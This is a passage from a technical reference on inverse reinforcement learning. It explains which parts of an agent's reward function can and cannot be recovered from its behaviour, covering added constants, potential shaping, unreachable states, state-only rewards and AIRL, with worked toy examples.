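in every state. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of state values, so the condition requires the policy to lead to next states at least as good, on average, as those that a leads to. If R is constant, all states have the same value, the left side is zero, and any policy passes. If R varies and one adds c to every entry, each value rises by c/(1 − γ). The subtraction removes that rise and leaves the original inequality, which some policies still fail.

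Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the constant-reward example has misled people into thinking rewards are never identifiable. An entropy-regularised agent has only one optimal policy for each reward function. If its reward is constant and it has the same number of actions in every state, it maximises only the randomness bonus, so it takes all actions equally often. A gardener with a constant reward would water on half of all days, but the gardener in the greenhouse waters on 85% of them, so an observer can reject the constant reward. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a wider class of randomness bonuses that also give exactly one optimal policy for each reward function.

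But an agent that acts uniformly at random need not have a constant reward. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one state has a reward 10 higher than the others, but every state is equally likely to come next whatever the agent does, so the agent, like the cat behind the locked door, has no reason to prefer one action to another.

### A constant on top of other rewards

Entropy regularisation doesn't help an observer detect the sea view, because the view raises the value of watering and waiting equally and so doesn't change the gardener's choices.

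Kim and colleagues therefore define even their stronger form of identifiability as recovering the reward up to an added constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* removes the constant by rescaling, so that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

A constant reward is also harmless in a task that ends, as long as the agent can't change how long the task lasts. Over exactly ten days, a view worth 2 a day adds about 13 to the gardener's total under every policy.

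### When the agent can end the task

Suppose an agent can exit, which pays 1 and ends the task, or stay, which pays 0 and gives it the same choice again. Now add c to the reward of every step, including the step on which it exits. The discount factor is 0.9. (This example and its numbers are original to this reference.)

| c | Exit at once | Stay for ever | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | −2 | exit |
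| 0 | 1 | 0 | exit |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | exit |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 | stay |

Exiting after a delay is never better than both of these options. The agent prefers staying to exiting when 10c exceeds 1 + c, which means c is greater than 1/9. An observer who sees it stay, and who knows that the reward for exiting is 1 higher than the reward for staying, can conclude that c is at least 1/9.

An entropy-regularised agent gives away more. With λ at 1, it exits on 22% of steps if c is 0 and on 12% if c is 0.2, so the same observer could work out c exactly. (It stays so often at c = 0 because exiting also gives up all future randomness bonuses.)

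The first problem also changes when the agent can exit. If every step gives a reward of 0.2 and there are no other rewards, the only optimal policy is to stay forever, and if every step gives −0.2, it is to exit immediately. Zero is the only constant reward that makes every policy optimal.

Many real tasks are of this kind. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews route-choice models in which a driver picks one road after another until she reaches her destination, where the trip ends. If each road carries a negative reward, she has a reason to arrive. An analyst who changed the rewards so that every road's was slightly positive could predict that she would drive in circles. Tran and colleagues recommend that models keep the condition for ending a trip explicit, partly because a model that predicts each turn well may still produce routes that never reach the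 destination.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Adding a constant c to the reward at each step is the same as potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, Φ is −2, and shaping adds 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 to the reward at each step. This makes the agent stay, even though potential shaping is supposed to preserve optimal policies.

When the discounted rewards are summed over a task of T steps, everything cancels except −Φ at the start and γᵀΦ at the end. In an endless task, the final term shrinks to zero. In a task that the agent can end, the agent chooses T. With Φ = −2, the final term is a penalty that shrinks the longer the agent delays it, so the agent never exits.

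Setting Φ to zero after the exit removes the penalty. The agent still gets 0.2 for staying, but the exit step now gives an extra 2, for a total of 3. If the agent stays for one step and then exits, it gets 0.2 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9. Exiting at once is better by 0.1, as it was when the two options were worth 1 and 0.9.

Giving the agent 0.2 on every step after the exit as well has the same result. Exiting is then worth 1 + 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 3. The added constant affected behaviour only because the agent stopped receiving it on exit.

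The requirement also applies to tasks with a fixed deadline. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all the reward functions that fit an entropy-regularised agent's behaviour over a fixed number of steps. Each choice of values for the states at every time gives one such reward function, as long as the values after the last step are zero.

If the reward function is also the same at every step, an observer can learn terms from a task with a deadline that they couldn't learn from an endless one. In an endless task, the gardener who loses 1 by watering and gains 3 from moist soil behaves exactly like one who loses 2.8 and gains 5. On the last day before the greenhouse closes, watering has no future benefit, so the first gardener waters with a probability of 27% and the second with a probability of 6%. Kim and colleagues prove that an observer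 can recover the reward function up to a constant if transitions are deterministic, there is a single starting state, the deadline is long enough, and there is some fixed time at which the agent could be in any state and taking any action. The greenhouse doesn't meet the last condition, because its weather is random and beyond the gardener's control, and an observer can't recover her reward for sunshine even with a deadline.

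The agent has to know about the deadline. If recording stops only because the observer's camera runs out of storage, the last recorded day is an ordinary day for the gardener. *Handling Time Limits*, in the documentation for the reinforcement-learning library Gymnasium, similarly distinguishes a state that ends the task from a time limit that the agent doesn't know about.

### Learned rewards that prolong or cut short an episode

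Added constants caused practical problems in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy demonstrations. In one family of methods, a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The learner's reward rises with D, so the learner is rewarded for acting like the demonstrator.

Researchers used several formulas for this reward. One, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. Most software gave zero reward after an episode ended, so the first formula encouraged the learner to prolong episodes and the second encouraged it to end them early, whatever the demonstrator had done.

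Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrated the first bias with a task that has two states and a goal. The demonstrator moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Using the never-negative formula and a fully trained discriminator, they calculated rewards of about 0.3 and 0.477 for these moves, and near zero for going back from the second state to the first. With γ at 0.99, copying the demonstrator gives a total of about 0.77, while going back once and then finishing gives about 1.06 because the learner collects the 0.3 twice.

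They also tested an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every state and action, so the learner's reward was a positive constant. The task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards without falling over. Without any demonstrations, the learner scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly on the demonstrator's actions. In a task of fixed length, a constant reward would have given the learner nothing to learn from. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has inferred anything from the demonstrations.

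The same formula, which never gives a negative reward, failed completely on tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. The learner had 600 demonstrations, which people gave using a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that it still often leads the learner to end the episode early instead of trying to copy the demonstrator. This happens because the discriminator can easily tell the two apart early in training, which makes the rewards mostly negative.

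They solved this by treating the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever and having the discriminator learn a reward r for that state. The return from the final step then includes an additional γr/(1 − γ). If the learned rewards are all too high by the same amount, the excess now continues after the end, so it doesn't affect when the learner finishes. With this change, the learner quickly came to imitate the human demonstrators on the robot-arm tasks.

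Later researchers built tests for the bias. In two tests from the *DERAIL* collection (2020), an agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards long episodes does well on the first and badly on the second. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends formulas that can give both positive and negative rewards, although the early exits that Kostrikov and colleagues saw suggest that the end of the episode needs separate treatment too. Episodes of fixed length avoid the bias altogether, and the documentation of imitation, a software library, has a warning about variable-length ones headed "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful".

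Some engineers still choose the sign of the reward to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a method that shifts learned rewards down until they are all negative, so that a robot doesn't put off finishing a task that ends on success. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move using recordings of human motion, adds a positive constant to every step so that robots don't learn to end episodes too soon. Both choices are sensible, but the engineer has to know whether ending an episode is good or bad. Because the engineer sets the overall level of such a reward, that level doesn't show how much a demonstrator enjoys the task.

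### A starting state the agent never returns to

A constant added to the rewards in a single state can also be impossible to recover from behaviour. Cao and colleagues consider a starting state that the agent leaves at once and never revisits. Adding any constant to the rewards in only that state does not change the agent's behaviour.

For example, suppose a bus drops a hiker at a car park. She has to set off immediately along one of two paths, and another bus picks her up somewhere else. She spends exactly one step in the car park whether she likes it or hates it, so her choice of path is evidence about what she expects to find along each one, but not about the car park. In the general test for action-independent terms, W is the car park's added reward in the car park and zero everywhere else. If the hiker could wait in the car park for as long as she wanted, how long she waited would be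 evidence of how much she liked it.

An observer therefore cannot recover this hiker's reward function up to a single constant, because the car park has its own constant. Cao and colleagues find a similar ambiguity when an agent has to alternate between two groups of states, such as days at work and evenings at home. Adding c to every reward at work and subtracting c/γ from every reward at home does not change the agent's behaviour, because the discounted loss each evening cancels that day's gain at work.

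The car park's constant matters if someone wants to know where the hiker would like to start. If she never returned to any car park she set off from, an observer could watch her start from a hundred of them and still not know which one she would choose.

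## Rewards for states the agent never reaches

The hiker collects the car park's reward once whichever path she takes, and the gardener collects her reward for sunshine on the same days whether or not she waters. A reward can also be hidden because the agent never collects it.

Suppose there is a cellar under the cat's kitchen, behind a door that never opens. The cat might love the cellar or hate it, and it would behave the same way in the rooms upstairs. The cellar's reward is a simple action-independent term, because it contributes zero to the cat's total reward from every room the cat can reach, under every policy.

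### Impossible, unreachable and unvisited

Skalse and colleagues let a reward depend on a whole transition (s, a, s'), meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. They call a transition impossible if action a never leads from s to s'. For example, the cat cannot stay in the hall and be in the kitchen a minute later, although it can reach both rooms.

A state or transition is unreachable if no possible sequence of transitions from a starting state includes it. The cellar is unreachable, and so is the step from the cellar to its coal chute, even though a cat in the cellar could take it. If someone put the cat in the cellar, the cellar would become a starting state, and its rewards would begin to affect what the cat does.

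An unvisited state is one that the agent could reach but doesn't. If the hall also leads to a bathroom where the shower is always running, an optimal cat may never go in. An entropy-regularised cat eventually visits every room it can reach. Only agents that rule out some actions completely, such as optimal ones, leave reachable states unvisited.

### One hidden reward, three amounts of evidence

An agent chooses once between going left and going right. Going left pays 1 and ends the task. Going right pays 0 and leads to a state u, which pays r and then ends the task. There is nothing to decide in u, and γ is 0.9, so going right is worth 0.9r. (This example and the calculations that use it are original to this reference.)

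If an optimal agent goes left, 0.9r can't be more than 1, so r is at most about 1.11. It could be any lower value, such as 1, −1 or −1,000,000.

An entropy-regularised agent sometimes goes right, and how often it does so depends on r:

log(π(right)/π(left)) = (0.9r − 1)/λ

The left-hand side is the log-odds. An observer who knows λ and that going left gives a reward of 1 can solve this equation for r. Now suppose going right ends the task with a reward of 0, so that no action leads to u. The log-odds are then −1/λ for every r. The table compares the cases, with λ set to 1.

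| r | Optimal agent | Entropy-regularised agent goes right | The same agent if u is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | 69% | 27% |
| 1 | left | 48% | 27% |
| 0 | left | 27% | 27% |
| −1 | left | 13% | 27% |
| −10 | left | 0.005% | 27% |

The observer needs to know the reward for going left because the log-odds depend only on the difference between the two options. If the reward for going left is an unknown amount L, an agent with r = 0 and L = 1 behaves exactly like one with r = 10 and L = 10.

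Even when r is identifiable, estimating it can take a great many observations. By the usual large-sample formula, if the true value of r is 0, the observer needs about 630 choices to estimate it with a standard error of 0.1. If the true value is −10, the agent goes right only about once in 22,000 choices, and the observer needs about 2.7 million choices for the same standard error. The rewards of the states an agent most wants to avoid are therefore the hardest to estimate from its behaviour.

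A state that is very hard to reach is similar. If going right leads to u only once in a thousand attempts and otherwise ends the task with no reward, r is still identifiable, but raising it from 0 to 100 only increases the agent's probability of going right from 26.9% to 28.7%.

### What recordings of an entropy-regularised agent leave open

Skalse and colleagues describe lost rewards of this kind with a mask, which is a change that lets the reward take any value on a chosen set of transitions and leaves it as it was elsewhere. They prove that unlimited recordings of an entropy-regularised agent determine its reward function up to three changes:

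- potential shaping;
- a mask of the unreachable transitions;
- successor-state redistribution, which changes how much each outcome of an action pays but keeps the average the same.

The sticking kitchen door, with its rewards of 100 and −99, was an example of redistribution. If every action has only one possible outcome, redistribution can change only the rewards of impossible transitions.

We can write all three changes as one condition. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same recordings exactly when there is a function Φ, equal to zero once the task has ended, such that

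E[R₂(s, a, s')] = E[R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)]

for every *reachable* state s and every action a. The average is over the possible next states s'. Nothing in the condition restricts rewards in unreachable states.

In the proof, unlimited recordings give the probability of every action in every reachable state. These probabilities determine the rewards in those states up to shaping and redistribution, by an argument like the one for the greenhouse. Rewards in unreachable states can't affect the probabilities, because the agent can never receive those rewards.

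The mask is needed because the observer has only recordings. A complete policy also specifies what the agent would do in states it never reaches, and Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who has the complete policy doesn't need the mask. For example, someone who could read a robot's program might find that it would turn left in the cellar 90% of the time. They would learn how much better turning left is than turning right there, but not whether the robot would like to be in the cellar. (An observer who can ask about imagined outcomes could find that out too.)

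### Why avoidance gives only an upper limit

Recordings of an optimal agent leave more open, because there are also reachable states that it doesn't visit. Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so an action it never takes in a visited state must be worse than the ones it does take. They prove that a reward function R' fits the recordings exactly when there is a function Ψ of the state, and a non-empty set of actions O(s) for each state, such that

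E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is in O(s). In visited states, O(s) has to be the set of actions that the agent takes. In all other states it can be any non-empty set.

Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under R'. The condition therefore requires the recorded actions to be best in every state the agent reaches. In every other state, some action must be best, but it doesn't matter which.

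In the left-or-right example, the agent visits the start and never visits u. If we keep the payoffs of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, then Ψ(start) = 1 and Ψ(u) = r. The inequality for going right becomes 0.9r < 1. It is strict because an agent that found both options equally good would sometimes go right. The value of r has no lower limit, because making u worse only gives the agent more reason to go left.

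Discounting raises the upper limit on r for distant states. If u were 20 steps away, with no rewards along the route, the inequality would be 0.9²⁰ × r < 1, which allows any r below about 8.2.

Even this limit holds only if the observer knows the reward for leaving the visited states. Otherwise, r could be 100, as long as the reward for going right is −90. The two amounts cancel once r is discounted, so going left is still better by 1. Skalse and colleagues say the reward for leaving the visited states must "compensate" for the value of the states beyond them.

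The missing lower limit matters if the agent's options change. Suppose someone closes the left-hand path and lets the agent stay where it is for a reward of 0. The agent should go right if r is 1 and stay if r is −1,000. Recordings of an optimal agent that always went left fit both values. An entropy-regularised agent would have given the observer at least some evidence about which was correct.

### One theorem for both kinds of hidden reward

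Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that covers both the weather and the cellar. Most of their paper is about how quickly estimates improve with more recordings. To interpret an error in an estimated reward, they first need to know which parts of the reward the recordings can determine.

They consider an entropy-regularised agent in a task of T steps. Its reward can depend on the state, the action and the time, but not on the next state. The states and actions can be continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that adding a term h to the reward leaves the distribution of recordings unchanged exactly when h is the sum of two parts, u and n:

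uₜ(s, a) = ψₜ(s) − E[ψₜ₊₁(s')], with ψ equal to zero after the last step

nₜ(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 with probability 1, at every step t

The first part is potential shaping averaged over the next state, without γ because the setting is undiscounted. The second part can take any value on events that have probability zero.

Suppose the greenhouse has a ten-day season, and the gardener would get a reward of −50 on any day when the bed was flooded, but nothing she does can flood it. Her reward for sunshine belongs to the first part, where ψ is the expected total reward from the remaining sunshine, and her reward for a flood belongs to the second.

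Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that h is hidden exactly when its advantage under the agent's policy is zero with probability 1. They compute this advantage from h alone, without the entropy bonuses. Sunshine has zero advantage because she gets the same amount from it whichever action she takes, and the flood does because she never gets anything from it. An observer can therefore use the same test for both without knowing which reason applies.

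The observer can apply this test before having any recordings. Whatever its reward, an entropy-regularised agent gives every available action positive probability, so the same events have probability zero for all such agents in a given environment. But the states that an optimal agent never visits depend on the reward the observer is trying to learn.

Many analysts describe a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as one point for watering and one for moist soil, and try to estimate the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the combinations of weights that behaviour can't determine are the same for every reward of this form. An analyst who knows the transition probabilities can therefore find these combinations by setting all the weights to zero, which makes the agent act at random, and calculating the advantage of each combination of features. In the ten-day greenhouse, behaviour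 would determine the weights on watering and moist soil but not those on sunshine and flooding.

With continuous actions, an event can be possible and still have probability zero. If an entropy-regularised gardener can set a heater to any temperature between 15 and 25 degrees, the probability that she sets it to *exactly* 20 is zero. A bonus of a million for exactly 20 would not change her behaviour, although an optimal gardener without entropy regularisation would choose 20 every time. Real people often choose round numbers, so in this case the model poorly predicts what we can learn from a person's behaviour.

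### When the environment changes

Skalse and Abate show that all the reward functions that fit an entropy-regularised agent's policy rank every policy in the same order in the environment where the observer learnt them. These rankings may no longer agree if someone later opens a cellar that was locked during learning, because the algorithm assigned the cellar's reward without any evidence from the agent's behaviour.

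A much smaller change can cause the same problem. Suppose an operator practises on a simulated crane whose grip holds 90% of the time, and an observer infers from her choices that each lift is worth 1 to her on average. The real crane's grip holds 91% of the time. Let x be her reward when the grip holds and y her reward when it slips. (The crane and its numbers are original to this reference.) To give a lift on the real crane an average reward of, say, −10, we need

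0.90x + 0.10y = 1

0.91x + 0.09y = −10

The solution is x = −109 and y = 991. An operator with these preferences would behave in the simulator exactly like one who gets a reward of 1 from every lift, but she would try to avoid lifting anything with the real crane.

Skalse and colleagues apply this reasoning to every action whose transition probabilities change. The old and new probabilities each add up to 1, so if they differ, neither list can be a multiple of the other. Therefore, for any chosen average under the new probabilities, some set of rewards produces it and still gives the observed average under the old ones. The easiest case is an action that can now lead to a previously impossible outcome, because the recordings place no limit on the reward for that outcome.

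Skalse and Abate strengthen this result with a measure of how much two reward functions disagree about the ranking of policies. It runs from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour can be as much as 1 apart in the new environment. This holds even when the two environments are nearly the same.

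This is possible because the rewards can be as large as necessary. If the observer knows that the operator's rewards lie between −10 and 10, then x and y differ by at most 20. Changing the probability of success by 0.01 can then change the average by at most 0.2, so a lift on the real crane is worth between 0.8 and 1.2. In general, the average reward for an action can't change by more than the range of possible rewards multiplied by the probability that moves from one outcome to another. A small difference between a simulator and reality is therefore much less worrying if the observer has good reason to rule out enormous rewards.

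As with the kitchen door, the problem disappears if the reward can't depend on the outcome, because x and y must then be equal and a lift is worth 1 on both cranes. Skalse and colleagues point out that this restriction is an assumption about the agent and may be wrong. For example, a crane operator probably cares whether she drops the load.

One could instead add two states to the model, "load held" and "load dropped", and attach the rewards to them. This doesn't help if there is only one way to lift. Adding 1 to the reward for "held" and subtracting 9 from the reward for "dropped" leaves the average in the simulator unchanged, so the observer can't detect the change. But if the operator can also lift slowly, with a grip that holds 99% of the time, how often she chooses the slow lift is evidence of how much she minds dropping the load.

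Two rewards that differ by potential shaping can lead to different behavior in a new environment, even when both depend only on the state and the action. Suppose the greenhouse hose develops a fault, so that watering leaves the soil moist only half the time. For the original gardener, watering is then better than waiting by 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.35. Her double loses 2.8 by watering and gains 5 from moist soil, so for her watering is worse than waiting by 0.55. With λ at 1, the original gardener now waters on 59% of days and her double on 37%.

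A learned reward may still work in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that very bad reward functions fit the data, but they don't prove that an algorithm will choose one. Many algorithms favor small or simple rewards, and would give the crane operator 1 for every lift rather than −109 and 991. That may well be sensible, but the observer has to justify it on other grounds, because both answers fit the recordings equally well.

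## Rewards that depend only on the state: when behaviour does reveal them

If two reward functions fit a crane operator's behaviour equally well, an observer needs to know or assume something more about her to choose between them. A common assumption is that the reward is state-only, meaning that it depends only on the current state. This is enough to recover the reward up to a constant in some environments, but not in the greenhouse, because the gardener's reward for sunshine is already state-only.

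### A reward function for every set of values

When Cao and colleagues counted one undetermined number per state, they were relying on a theorem about entropy-regularised agents. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward function leads to the policy π and the values v:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

This is the softmax formula rearranged, with v in place of V, so no other reward function could work. It remains to check that an agent with this reward really has the values v. Let D(s) be the agent's true value in s minus v(s). Substituting f into the equation for the true value gives

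D(s) = λ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γE[D(s')]/λ)

The right-hand side is a kind of average of γE[D(s')] over the actions, so it lies between γ times the smallest D and γ times the largest. The largest D is therefore at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest D can't be negative, so D is zero everywhere.

Suppose watering no longer reduces the gardener's reward, which is now 3 for moist soil plus 10 for sunshine. Watering is then worth 2.7 more than waiting, and with λ at 1 she waters on 94% of days. (The greenhouse and cat calculations in this section are original to this reference.) If an observer sets v to zero in every state, the formula gives a reward of −0.07 for watering and −2.77 for waiting, whatever the soil and the weather. This reward describes a gardener who likes watering for its own sake and has no interest in tomorrow's soil. Cao and colleagues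 point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume an agent this short-sighted.

To choose between such explanations, the observer needs either a restriction on the reward or more data, such as the same agent's behaviour in a sufficiently different environment.

### What the state-only assumption adds

If the reward is state-only, the formula for f has to give the same number for every action in s. Setting the expressions for two actions a and b equal gives

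λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E[v(s') | s, a] − E[v(s') | s, b])

How strongly the agent prefers one action over another therefore measures how much better the first action's destination is than the second's. Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward explains a policy if and only if some function v satisfies this equation for every state and every pair of actions.

The cat with the open door crosses from the hall in 71% of its minutes there, so the left side is 0.9 when λ is 1. Crossing leads to the kitchen and staying leads to the hall, so the kitchen's value is higher by 0.9/0.9 = 1. The cat has the same two options in both rooms, so the whole difference in value must come from the rewards, and the reward for a minute in the kitchen is 1 higher than for a minute in the hall. The cat's other possible reward function, which gave a reward of 0.9 for each minute that ended in the kitchen,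 is ruled out because it isn't state-only.

The equation can also show that the assumption is false. Since both rooms offer the same destinations, a cat with a state-only reward must stay in the kitchen as often as it crosses into it from the hall. If it crosses in 71% of minutes but stays in only 60%, no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues suggest that the observer could then choose v by least squares, which gives a reward that, in one sense, depends on the action as little as possible.

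When a state-only reward does fit, the observer still has to ask whether others fit too. Suppose v and v + κ both satisfy the equation. Subtracting one version from the other leaves

E[κ(s') | s, a] = E[κ(s') | s, b]

Constant functions always satisfy this condition. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when no other functions satisfy it.

In the hall, one action keeps the cat there and the other takes it to the kitchen, so the condition requires κ to be the same in both rooms. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the general ambiguity of IRL with an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. For the cat, these two explanations differ only by a constant.

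If a non-constant κ satisfies the condition, adding it to v changes the reward by κ(s) − γE[κ(s')]. This change is at least (1 − γ) max κ in the state where κ is largest and at most (1 − γ) min κ in the state where κ is smallest, so it can't be constant. It also has the form given by the general test for action-independent terms. The rewards that the observer misses are therefore the action-independent terms that depend only on the state.

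### The greenhouse when water is free

The gardener's reward is now state-only, so we can apply the condition to her. Take any function κ of the four states. Let d(sun) be the amount by which κ is higher for moist soil than for dry soil on a sunny day, and let d(rain) be the same amount on a rainy day. Watering makes tomorrow's soil moist, waiting leaves it dry, and neither affects the weather. The two actions therefore have the same expected κ when

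0.8 × d(sun) + 0.2 × d(rain) = 0, if today is sunny

0.4 × d(sun) + 0.6 × d(rain) = 0, if today is rainy

The only solution is d(sun) = d(rain) = 0. So κ satisfies the condition exactly when it is the same for moist and dry soil, and therefore depends only on the weather. Functions of the weather are the only choices of κ that behaviour does not reveal.

A function of the weather has two free numbers, one for sun and one for rain. Adding the same amount to both is the usual constant, so beyond that constant, the observer also cannot recover the difference between a sunny day and a rainy one. The reward function has four numbers, one for each state, and the observer recovers two facts about them: moist soil is worth 3 more than dry soil on sunny days, and 3 more on rainy days. Without the state-only assumption, four dimensions would be undetermined instead of two.

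The same calculation works for any exogenous variable. If it has n values, adding any reward to each of them leaves behaviour unchanged, so the observer cannot determine n − 1 dimensions of the reward, beyond the constant. With five kinds of weather, that is four dimensions. If the gardener's reward also depends on the day of the week, there are 35 combinations of weather and day, and 34 dimensions are undetermined.

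The loss can be larger, because the two equations above have a single solution only when today's weather helps predict tomorrow's. Suppose each day is sunny with probability ½, regardless of the day before. Then a gardener who values moist soil at 3 in any weather waters exactly as often as one who values it at 6 on sunny days and 0 on rainy days. Both must decide whether to water before they know anything about tomorrow's weather, and both value moist soil at 3 on average.

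If the weather is only slightly predictable, the observer can tell these two gardeners apart in principle, but doing so may be very hard in practice. If sun follows sun with probability 0.51 and follows rain with probability 0.49, the gardener who values moist soil only in the sun waters on 94.0% of sunny days and 93.4% of rainy ones, while the other waters on 93.7% of both. Cao and colleagues warn that even when their conditions for uniqueness hold, small errors in estimating the policy or the transition probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the equations come close to having other solutions.

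### When the assumption is wrong but still fits

The cat's behaviour showed that its reward was not state-only, because it stayed in the kitchen too rarely. The behaviour of the original gardener, who loses 1 every time she waters, does not show this. She waters on 85% of days in every state, and watering is worth 1.7 more to her than waiting. An observer who wrongly assumes that her reward is state-only will look for a reward for moist soil, m, such that 0.9m = 1.7, which gives m ≈ 1.89. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, so the observer cannot tell from the data that moist soil is really worth 3 to her and that watering itself lowers her reward.

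The mistake leads to a wrong prediction once the hose develops its fault and watering works only half the time. The observer calculates that watering beats waiting by 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.89 = 0.85 and so predicts that she will water on 70% of days, but she waters on 59%.

The cost of watering doesn't have to be zero, as long as the observer knows it. Any two candidate rewards then include the same cost, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so their difference depends only on the state. The conclusions about which terms are lost, including the one about sunshine, therefore still hold.

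### Linked states and varied actions

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm around the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. They wanted to learn a reward in one environment and use it in another with different transition probabilities. They call a learnt reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities considered.

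One argument for state-only rewards uses an agent that repeatedly chooses between two doors. Door a leads to room A, where the agent gets a reward of 1, and door b leads to room B, where it gets −1. After either room it returns to the start. An observer could also suppose that the agent gets 1 for choosing door a and −1 for choosing door b, since this too predicts that it will always choose a. If someone then swaps the rooms, an agent rewarded for the room it enters switches to door b, while an agent rewarded for the door it chooses keeps choosing a and ends up in room B every time.

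Restricting the learnt reward to the state rules out the second explanation. Fu and colleagues also proposed a condition, which they call decomposability, under which only one state-only reward remains, up to a constant. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is also linked to s₃. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked to each other. Fu and colleagues note that if the agent can get from any state to any other, adding a chance of staying put in every state makes the environment decomposable.

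The condition correctly identifies several of the problems in earlier sections. The hiker's car park has no links, because no state leads to it. An agent that alternates between days at work and evenings at home has two separate groups of linked states, and each group can have its own constant. When the door is locked, the hall and the kitchen each lead only to themselves, so they are not linked.

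But the greenhouse is decomposable too. After any day, the soil may be moist or dry and the weather sunny or rainy, so every state can lead to all four. According to the theorem, an observer should be able to recover the gardener's state-only reward up to a constant, but we have just seen that the observer can't.

The gap is in one step of the proof. Fu and colleagues consider two state-only rewards that produce the same policy and correctly show that the difference between their values has the same *average* over next states for every action. They then conclude that this difference is the same in every possible next state. This follows if each action leads to one certain state, but not if the outcome is random. In the greenhouse, the total from sunshine is 71.875 starting from a sunny day and 56.25 starting from a rainy one. After a sunny day, the average total is 68.75 whether the gardener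 waters or waits, even though the two possible totals differ by more than 15.

Cao and colleagues say that Fu and colleagues did not state the role of actions precisely, and that on some readings their condition is insufficient. Cao and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent with only one action, which can lead from any state to any other. All the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward.

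Their corrected version also requires that either transitions are deterministic or, in every state, the agent has at least as many independent actions as there are possible next states. Actions are independent if none of their lists of transition probabilities is a weighted combination of the others. Under either condition, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. With enough independent actions, the observer can combine the equations for different actions into ones that each involve a single next state, as if the transitions were deterministic.

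| Environment | All states linked? | Enough independent actions? | State-only reward recoverable up to a constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, open door | yes | yes | yes |
| Cat, door from the hall opens half the time | yes | yes | yes |
| Cat, locked door | no | yes | no |
| Greenhouse, random weather | yes | no | no |
| Greenhouse, sun and rain on alternate days | no | yes | no |

The sticking door shows that randomness alone doesn't prevent an observer from recovering the reward. Crossing leads to the kitchen or the hall with probability ½ each, and staying leads to the hall, so the cat has two independent actions and two possible next states. Its choices reveal how the average value of the two rooms compares with the hall's value, and the observer can work out the kitchen's value from that.

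The gardener has two actions and four possible next states. Giving her more actions, such as running a drainage pump or a sprinkler, wouldn't help, because every action after a sunny day would leave the probability of sun tomorrow at 0.8. No combination of such actions can separate moist soil on a sunny day from moist soil on a rainy one. A problem that includes an exogenous variable with a random future therefore never meets the requirement for enough independent actions.

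If the exogenous variable follows a fixed schedule, as in the last row, the linking condition fails. Every state that can follow a sunny day is rainy, so sunny and rainy states are never linked. Decomposability therefore rules out cases where the reward depends on a scheduled variable, such as the day of the week, but not cases where it depends on weather that varies randomly.

### Transferring a reward to a new maze or a damaged robot

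The algorithm that Fu and colleagues proposed, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses the same kind of discriminator as the imitation-learning methods, but gives it a particular form:

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here π is the learner's policy, g is the estimated reward and h is a shaping term. When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so f equals log π(a|s), which is the advantage when λ is 1. If transitions are deterministic and all states are linked, g must be the true state-only reward plus a constant, and h must be the true value plus a constant. The gap doesn't affect this proof, because the proof explicitly assumes deterministic transitions.

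In the first experiment, Fu and colleagues generated environments with 16 states, four actions and random transition probabilities. Taking any action in one of the states gave a reward of 1. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action learnt a shaped reward.

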